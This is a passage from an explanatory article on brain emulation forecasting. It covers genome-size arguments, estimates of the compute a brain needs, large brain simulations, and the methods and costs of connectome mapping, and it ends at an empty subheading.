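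### Why a short description can be hard to find

Kurzweil's calculation is weakest as evidence about dates, because the length of a description has little to do with the effort of discovering it. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but nobody can find it by trial and error because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. A 25-million-byte program is one of 2²⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length. Engineers use clues to narrow the search, so the time they need depends on how good those clues are, and we can't infer that from the size of the genome.

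The human genome contains most of the short description of the brain, and anyone can download it, but no one can work out from it how a brain thinks. The Scientific American post cites a New York Times report that, ten years after the first draft of the human genome, geneticists were almost back where they started in knowing where to look for the causes of common diseases.

Myers's best examples concern single proteins. RHEB, a protein active in the brain, is a chain of only 184 amino acids, and he joked that Kurzweil would reduce it to 12 bytes. Its coding sequence takes 552 letters, or 138 bytes. The joke is a little unfair, because Kurzweil's compression comes largely from removing repeats and so wouldn't shrink every gene equally. But biologists learned through experiments, rather than by reading the sequence, that RHEB helps to switch on one group of proteins and has the opposite effect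 on another. Myers correctly predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence, although programs have since become very good at predicting the shapes into which proteins fold.

Kurzweil could reply that he never meant to work from the genome sequence. The genome's size also helps him against Allen and Greaves, because it is too small for evolution to have refined every circuit individually. This objection doesn't apply if they mean that evolution refined the rules that produce the circuits.

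How much this helps depends on what the 25 million bytes contain. They might describe a few general learning rules and many details about keeping cells alive, which a machine wouldn't need. Or they might describe thousands of special arrangements, each needed for some part of human intelligence. Compression makes the second possibility more worrying, because a file that is as short as it can be has no repetition left, and no simpler theory can reproduce everything in it. If most of the file mattered for intelligence, researchers would have to discover millions of bytes of separate detail.

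Myers also complained that Kurzweil had never measured how much scientists already know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast they are learning. Even with the genome estimate of 25 million bytes, nobody can say how many of those bytes neuroscientists have understood so far, so nobody can calculate a rate of progress and use it to predict when they will finish.

### The genomic bottleneck

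Zador, who later led the 2022 call for more research combining neuroscience and AI, drew a conclusion about learning from the same mismatch, which he calls the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has ample room to specify every one. The human genome doesn't have room to specify every synapse in the human brain, so it has to specify rules for wiring instead. Even a very short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid.

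Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, although so small a genome might suggest a nearly blank brain that learns everything. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth and a colt can walk within hours, which leaves very little time for learning. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Even when animals learn, they often start from an inherited framework. A young rat's hippocampus begins to form a map the first time the rat explores open ground, although the contents of the map depend on the place. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, by contrast, argues that large parts of the brain learn from scratch.

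On this view, the genome is short because natural selection compressed the results of a search that spanned hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of animals. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly describes the genome as a compressed model that evolution encoded over generations and that each individual decodes as it develops. A modest number of bytes can therefore represent a great deal of trial and error, which engineers would have to repeat, replace or avoid.

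Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large artificial neural network to perform a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one to act as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

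The researchers wanted a small network G that makes the following quantity as low as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error rate before any training of its own. H is the amount of information in the small network, which they measured by its number of adjustable values, and γ sets the weight of brevity relative to accuracy. In practice they fixed the size of the small network and reduced the error. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. In the digit experiment they repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

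| Task | Values in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A small genome is poor evidence for a blank brain. In the first row of the table, fewer than 2,000 numbers encode a fairly good ability to read digits, while a network with random connections gets about 10% on either task. On the video game BeamRider, starting performance stayed nearly perfect even after about 3,500-fold compression.

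The results for learning were less encouraging. The compressed photograph networks started with a higher score than ordinary ones but then improved along the same curve. The digit network's inherited connections slightly slowed it in learning to recognise clothing. Inherited connections were more useful when the tasks had more in common. A network built for the photographs learned to read house numbers as quickly from the compressed version as from a full copy of its connections, although the compressed version had 92 times fewer values.

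Compression also seemed to make networks less likely to learn awkward ways of moving. In a simulation, ordinary networks controlling a cheetah-like animal often learned to tumble or slide along on its back, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted faster. In a related result, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, on two test problems, networks with feedback loops handled increasing difficulty better when they were built from compressed rules than when they were trained directly.

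The largest compression in these experiments is only a few thousandfold, whereas the human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest workable genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so greater compression is possible in principle. Their method also has an advantage over evolution, because it copies what the large network has learned directly back into the small one, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their genes. The experiments show that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but the researchers found them by first training the large networks on the tasks.

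## How much computing power a brain would need

Kurzweil had to compare his chart of computing prices with the amount of computing a brain model would need. Forecasters have estimated that amount separately, since it can't be worked out from the genome's size.

Most recent estimates use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a computer does per second. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed estimates ranging from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce.

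### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power without modelling neurons. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do and scaled up from there. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is fairly clear and robot vision programs do something similar.

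1. About a million fibres leave the retina through the optic nerve. Each reports edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
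4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The scaling in step 3 assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Scaling by number of neurons instead would cut Moravec's answer to a hundredth, because he gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that one of his earlier estimates did scale by neuron count and came to 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure.

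Step 2 assumes that the retina does little more than detect edges and motion. Moravec's figures work out to 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre in the optic nerve. Some artificial neural networks that predict when retinal cells will spike use at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell, by Carlsmith's figures. The retina may do much more than Moravec thought, or these networks may just be an inefficient way to do its job.

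Moravec used chess to support his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about 1/30 of his estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess, which would explain why the two were so closely matched. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/300 would have sounded plausible too if the retina method had given a figure ten times as high.

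Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time by other means. So his figure is for a machine that does what a brain does, and copying a brain cell by cell would take more computing power.

He predicted that this much power would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s, and suggested that humanlike machines would make economic sense at a price of $1,000. In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) used by AI developers, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. An instruction isn't exactly equivalent to a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough. His hardware forecast was close, although the price in 2020 was still about ten times the $1,000 he suggested.

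### Counting synapses

The most common approach is to count what happens at the synapses:

computing power = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOPs per spike

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Each of these inputs from Carlsmith varies by at most a factor of 100, but together they make the high total 10,000 times the low one.

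These firing rates may look low, but spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged even 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated that they average 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings can give a higher figure because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed average rates near that. In 1999 Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second for each of 100 trillion connections, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second.

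With Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's total falls to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Better biological data therefore sometimes lowers the estimate, although writers who stress the brain's complexity usually expect it to raise it.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the point neuron model. When a spike arrives, the program adds that synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. In a real synapse, the channels that let charged atoms into the cell open and close over time, which can affect when the receiving neuron fires. One researcher allows 40 FLOPs per spike for this process. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers it and leaves room for things he may have missed.

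The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, each synapse needs 1,000 updates per second, so even one FLOP per update comes to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This programming choice multiplies the total by 1,000 to 10,000.

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update each neuron many times between spikes. The table below uses Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed per neuron and assumes about 100 billion neurons.

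| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which can reproduce many firing patterns | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through the cell's membrane | 1 million | 10¹⁷ |

Learning requires additional computation because synapses change strength. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for this and gives several reasons to think it won't dominate the total. Growing a new synapse is rare compared with firing, and the standard method of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation needed to run them. However, nobody knows which learning method the brain uses, and some conceivable methods would need far more computation.

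### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might be able to do various human tasks. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. He compared four ways to make the estimate:

| Method | Approach | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Model the brain's signalling in enough detail to do its tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
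| Functional | Scale up from a machine that does the job of one brain region | 10¹⁴ instructions per second (Moravec) |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power supply by the least energy an operation can use | at most about 10²² operations per second |
| Communication | Compare how fast brains and computers pass signals along connections | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (AI Impacts) |

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature it comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

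20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Anders Sandberg published a slightly higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016. A FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, so a limit on single-bit operations should be generous as a limit on FLOPs. Carlsmith doubts that the brain would need more than this, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. The principle covers only operations that erase information, and simulating a physical process on a digital computer can take many more operations than the process seems to involve.

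The communication method starts from the number of connections that signals cross in the brain each second. AI Impacts calculated the ratio of that quantity to FLOP/s in a few computers and assumed brains have a similar ratio. Carlsmith did not vet the result. He gives the mechanistic method the most weight and the functional method less, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

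Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned towards low figures.

Studying a brain can show that some amount of computing power is enough without showing that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

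For his figure, he also assumes that someone already has the right software. Developing that software can take much more computation than running it. One image-recognition network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Forecasts of when AI will arrive therefore also need an estimate of the computation required for training.

### How much detail a copy needs

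Moravec and Carlsmith were asking what it takes to match the brain's abilities. The cost of an emulation depends on the level of detail it reproduces. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for several levels in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| Level of detail | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
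| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates in the table are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't seem to match the method used for the rest. With 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 time steps per second and 10 FLOPs per synapse at each step, it should be 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second.

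Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation expected the necessary level of detail to be somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. The computing power required varies by a factor of 10 million across that range. The participants were also unlikely to be typical neuroscientists.

One researcher's estimates can differ by even more when the level of detail changes. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2012 that a very detailed brain simulation would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2018 he estimated that simulating the brain's molecules would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

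Some researchers think that even matching the brain's abilities would take far more computing power than a model of point neurons needs. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so a branch can process its inputs before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore treated a neuron as similar to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network often used to recognise images. He considered his figure a lower bound because it left out the proteins and genes inside the cell, which he thought also process information.

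Later work gave some support to high estimates. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's calculation, running the network takes about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed the receptors' effects, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

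However, a system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily doing much useful computing. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues also expected that a smaller network could make the same predictions. They proposed a good test, teaching a single cortical neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn to do this, that would be strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out a lot of useful computing.

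A more general reply to Dettmers is that a process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. If a simpler formula produces the same signals, the program can use that instead. Many of the chemical processes that Dettmers left out take seconds or minutes, so the program might not need to update them often. But a slow change can depend on fast events that the program has to track.

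Including dendrites may also add little computation. Suppose that simulating a neuron takes one FLOP to add each of its 1,000 inputs and 10 more to determine whether it fires, for a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among 10 dendritic branches, each with its own 10-FLOP threshold, raises the total to only 1,120, including 10 FLOPs to add up the branches' outputs. But these totals are for one full update of each model. If the point-neuron model computes only when a spike arrives, while the branches need updating every millisecond, then including 100 or 1,000 branches could multiply the computation by a similar factor.

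The locust has a neuron that helps it avoid collisions. The electrical activity in its dendrites and cell body is complicated, but researchers think the cell performs multiplication, addition and a logarithm. A programmer who knows this can write the three operations directly, rather than having to simulate the cell's membrane and hope to get the same result.

Knowledge of what a circuit does can substitute for computing power. The low estimates are therefore more relevant to extracting the brain's principles, and the high ones to copying a brain without understanding it. If neuroscience advances slowly, as Allen and Greaves expected, copying will need more computing power as well as more time.

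### Memory and data transfer

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. A computer also has to store the model and move data to the processors in time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does.

A rough calculation with the V100 shows why. Suppose a model has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike per second, and each spike takes one FLOP to process. Based on the estimate of the adult brain's wiring, the list of every connection and its strength takes up about 525 terabytes. The processor has to look up a synapse's entry each time a spike arrives there, so every second it reads as much data as the entire list contains.

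| Task | Requirement | One V100 | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading synapses | 525 terabytes per second | about 0.9 terabytes per second | about 580 |
| Storing synapses | 525 terabytes | at most 32 gigabytes | about 16,400 |

One processor could do the calculations, but storing the model would take more than 16,000. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total, and he expected computers to continue to have roughly a megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed. Graphics processors have much less memory for their speed than he expected. By his rule, a V100 should have about 3,000 times as much memory as it does.

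Using thousands of processors also creates a communication problem, because a neuron's partners may be on many different chips. Spikes sent between chips have to arrive before the receiving neuron's next update. Processors that finish early have to wait, and faster arithmetic doesn't remove this delay. The brain avoids much of this because each synapse stores its strength where it uses it.

A simulation can use less memory by doing more computation. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model in the earlier table, ran a large brain simulation without the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory that storing its synapses would have required. His program instead recalculated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. This works if a rule generates the connections, but it would not work for a copy of a particular person's brain, whose wiring no short rule can reproduce.

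Most of these difficulties do not apply to small brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's.

### Two large simulations

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They used about 14,000 GPUs, and the model took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

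Each GPU had to handle about 6 million neurons. The simplest spiking models need between 5,000 and 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, a GPU would need less than 10¹¹ FLOP/s to update its neurons in real time, under a thousandth of what a V100 can do. If the Fudan neurons need anything like that much computation, arithmetic can't explain why the model ran so slowly. Delays in fetching and moving data are a more likely reason.

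The Fudan team inferred the model's wiring from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). MRI can show the routes of large bundles of nerve fibres in a living person, but individual synapses are far too small to resolve. Modellers can therefore use the scans to estimate how strongly two regions connect, but they have to fill in which neuron connects to which. Zanichelli and colleagues add that simulations approaching human scale have relied on simplified neurons.

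The run shows that existing hardware can store and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It provides much less evidence about whether the network works like a brain, since a network of the same size with random connections would have placed similar demands on the machine.

In 2025 another team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 8,600 times as many neurons and at least 3,800 times as many synapses. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is more than the top of Carlsmith's range for matching a human brain's abilities. The team used it for only part of a mouse's brain because simulating a brain's cells usually takes far more computing than Carlsmith thinks is necessary to match the brain's abilities.

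The mouse simulation also left out the rest of the brain, which constantly exchanges signals with the cortex in a real animal. A larger computer could include those regions, but a faithful model of them would also need biological measurements that more computing power can't provide.

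## How brains are mapped, and what the maps cost

Anyone copying a brain needs a map of its wiring, called a connectome. Researchers have mapped every neuron of a worm and a fruit fly, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse or human brain. Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the same basic method works across species and that larger brains mainly pose problems of scale, cost and labour. If he is right, the date of a human connectome depends mostly on how quickly the work gets cheaper.

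### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping a brain destroys it. Researchers pump preserving chemicals through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, then remove the brain and stain it, usually with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. Chemicals spread slowly through thick tissue, and microscopes hold only small blocks, so even small brains have to be cut up. According to RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), the team behind the newest fly map cut the nervous system into 66 pieces. Slabs about a millimetre thick work reliably, but cutting them smoothly is harder in bigger brains.

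There are several ways to image a slab. A diamond knife can shave off sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), which a microscope photographs one by one. Alternatively, the microscope can photograph the slab's surface, then photograph it again after a beam of ions removes the top 5 to 20 nanometres. The ion beam gives finer detail in depth, but it destroys each layer, so nobody can retake a bad image. With the knife, a torn or lost section leaves a gap in every neuron that passes through it.

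The images need very high resolution because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams and average up to 200 million voxels per second, including downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of these microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging it in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes.

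Ion-beam microscopes are far slower. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) used seven of them for 13 months to image the 0.082 cubic millimetres of a male fly's central nervous system. At that rate, the same machines would take about 6,600 years to image a mouse brain.

At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The human images would fill more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025, which was roughly 16,000 exabytes. One compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later steps, which would reduce the human images to about 20 exabytes.

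Software then aligns the images into one continuous volume. If an image is slightly out of place, a thin axon can seem to continue as its neighbour, and such misalignments cause many of the later errors. The male fly map also had gaps where the team had cut the tissue into pieces. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains that his team used a generative model to make the tissue look seamless. This helps the tracing software continue across a gap, although the generated image is only a guess at what was there.

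Tracing software then works out which voxels belong to the same cell, producing a huge number of three-dimensional fragments, some of them wrong. A split error breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons together. Even rare mistakes add up, because a millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would follow the whole millimetre only about 37% of the time.

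People have to find and correct these errors, a job called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron with many branches. The totals for the two complete adult fly maps support his fruit fly estimate. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* gives 33 person-years for the female brain, and Berg and colleagues estimate 44 for the male. At 2,000 working hours a year, those totals work out to about 28 minutes per neuron for the female and 32 for the male.

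Finally, researchers annotate the map, mainly by sorting the neurons into types by their shape and connections. Berg and colleagues found 11,691 types among 166,691 neurons, an average of 14 neurons per type. They matched 97.5% of the neurons to types in earlier fly maps. This is some evidence against the idea that every circuit has its own design, though a fly still has a very large number of neuron types.

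Sorting neurons into types involves judgement. When researchers compared two earlier fly maps, they had to revise more than 44% of the cell types in one of them. The male map led to changes for only about 4% of the neurons in the earlier female map, so the definitions seem to be becoming more stable. Electron microscope images contain little information about molecules, so software has to predict each synapse's neurotransmitter from the synapse's appearance.

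### The maps so far

| Map | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Volume | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 | under 0.01 mm³ | traced by hand |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 50 million | about 0.05 mm³ | whole brain |
| Human cortex, sample | 2024 | about 16,000 | 150 million | about 1 mm³ | 104 neurons at release |
| Mouse cortex, sample (MICrONS) | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 1 mm³ | about 1,700 neurons |
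| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | about 166,700 | 124 million between proofread neurons | 0.082 mm³ | whole nervous system |

The worm map combined images from several animals. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, was a graduate student at the laboratory that made the worm map. He told IBTimes Australia that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons automatically. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough and traced the neurons on photographic prints with coloured markers instead.

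The mouse and human samples contain more synapses than the fly maps, but they are tiny parts of a brain. A cubic millimetre is 0.2% of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the MICrONS mouse sample took more than 150 scientists seven years. They recorded activity in the tissue while the mouse was alive, then cut it into 25,000 sections, and the data came to 1.6 petabytes. The article reports 200,000 neurons in the sample, while Zanichelli and colleagues report about 120,000.

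Most of the wiring in those two samples is still unchecked. Proofreaders have corrected about 2% of the mouse neurons and under 1% of the human ones. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected.

Even a "complete" map has many gaps. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially every neuron they could trace in the male fly. Their software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but the team could assign both sides to proofread neurons for only 40.1% of these connections. This gives about 125 million connections, close to the 124.2 million that RedState reports from the final version, published in *Cell* in September 2026. Each of the remaining connections involves at least one fragment that nobody has attached to a proofread neuron. The software also misses about 19% of real synapses, and about 18% of those it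 detects aren't real.

The next whole brain to be mapped is likely to be a larval zebrafish's, which would be the first from an animal with a backbone. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. Schons says they expected to finish the connectome in 2026, but *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a news article about the male fly map, says it was still under construction that September.

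Researchers plan to map larger samples of mouse brain before attempting a whole one. The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and hopes to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### Swelling the tissue

Electron microscopes are expensive, and their images are grey. Light microscopes are cheaper and can show molecules in colour, but they normally can't separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart. A synapse can be smaller than that, and an axon can be only about 50 nanometres wide.

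Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets round this limit by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak a thin section in chemicals that form a gel, anchor the tissue's molecules to it and add water. The gel swells like the absorbent material in a nappy, pulling the molecules apart evenly so that their arrangement stays the same. If the tissue expands 20 times in each direction, a microscope that can resolve 250 nanometres can resolve 12.5 nanometres of the original tissue. The volume grows by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would swell to about four litres.

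The gel also lets researchers attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins. LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, uses labels to show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. It can also show gap junctions, tiny channels that link cells electrically and are hard to find with an electron microscope. The table below compares LICONN with the fastest electron microscopes, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

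| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about molecules | very little | labels for chosen proteins |
| Voxels per second | 100 to 200 million | about 17 million |
| Equipment | up to $10 million per microscope | a standard light microscope |
| Volume imaged at this level of detail | about 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | about 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours |

At LICONN's speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, or 75 microscopes about five years. Seventy-five is a plausible number of ordinary microscopes, and better optics should make each one faster. But the LICONN sample was about 1/500,000 of a mouse brain, and the calculation assumes that researchers can expand, label and image thousands of sections without losing the connections between them. Other researchers have imaged entire expanded mouse brains much faster, though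 at lower resolution.

X-rays can image thicker pieces of tissue, which reduces cutting. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE has reached one cubic millimetre per minute and plans to image a whole human brain, which would take a single X-ray station about two and a half years at that speed. However, the images' voxels are 300 nanometres wide, six times the width of the thinnest axons, so they would show cells and long-distance connections but not individual synapses.

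### Barcodes and automatic proofreading

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make tracing errors matter less by giving each neuron its own label. Engineered viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins. Researchers then expand the tissue and reveal the proteins with coloured antibodies over several rounds of staining. If two fragments on opposite sides of a damaged section carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if nobody can trace the path between them.

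Twenty-five proteins, each either present or absent, give 2²⁵ possible barcodes, or about 34 million. In a human brain, more than 2,000 neurons would share each barcode. But most neurons with the same barcode are far apart, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons, or one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. A virus injected into the blood reaches 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. If it reached 20% of neurons at random, only 4% of synapses would connect two barcoded neurons. The proteins also have to spread evenly along each axon, because a barcode that looks different at the far end could identify the wrong cell. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that whole-brain mapping with barcodes isn't yet possible.

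Google's PATHFINDER is meant to automate the proofreader's judgement instead. It generates many possible ways to join fragments, and a separate model with a wider view scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron. That model was trained on thousands of examples that people had checked. Januszewski and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times faster. At that speed, a mouse neuron would take about 29 minutes, down from 40 hours, which is roughly as long as a fly neuron takes today.

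Januszewski's team tested PATHFINDER on high-quality electron microscope images of mouse tissue, and it might help less with other images. Finished maps don't yet show such a large reduction in human work. The male fly map took slightly more human work per neuron than the female fly map, although it also included the nerve cord. If the 84-fold gain holds up, it should be obvious in the next large mouse map.

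### What each neuron costs

Schons puts the cost of the 1986 worm map at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or $5 million in total. Recent maps of flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. The table below applies each rate to the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain and the 86 billion in a human brain.

| Cost per neuron | Where the rate comes from | Mouse | Human |
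|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | worm, 1986 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | rodent proofreading today | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | recent fly and zebrafish maps | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a $1 billion human map | $700,000 | $860 million |

The $100 rate is too low for mammals because their neurons are larger. The male fly map covers about 490 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron. A mouse brain has about 7,100 and a human brain about 14,000, so researchers must image 15 to 30 times as much tissue for each cell.

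The $1 projection comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary from Schons's project. The cost took almost 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve about every nine months.

### Two estimates for a mouse

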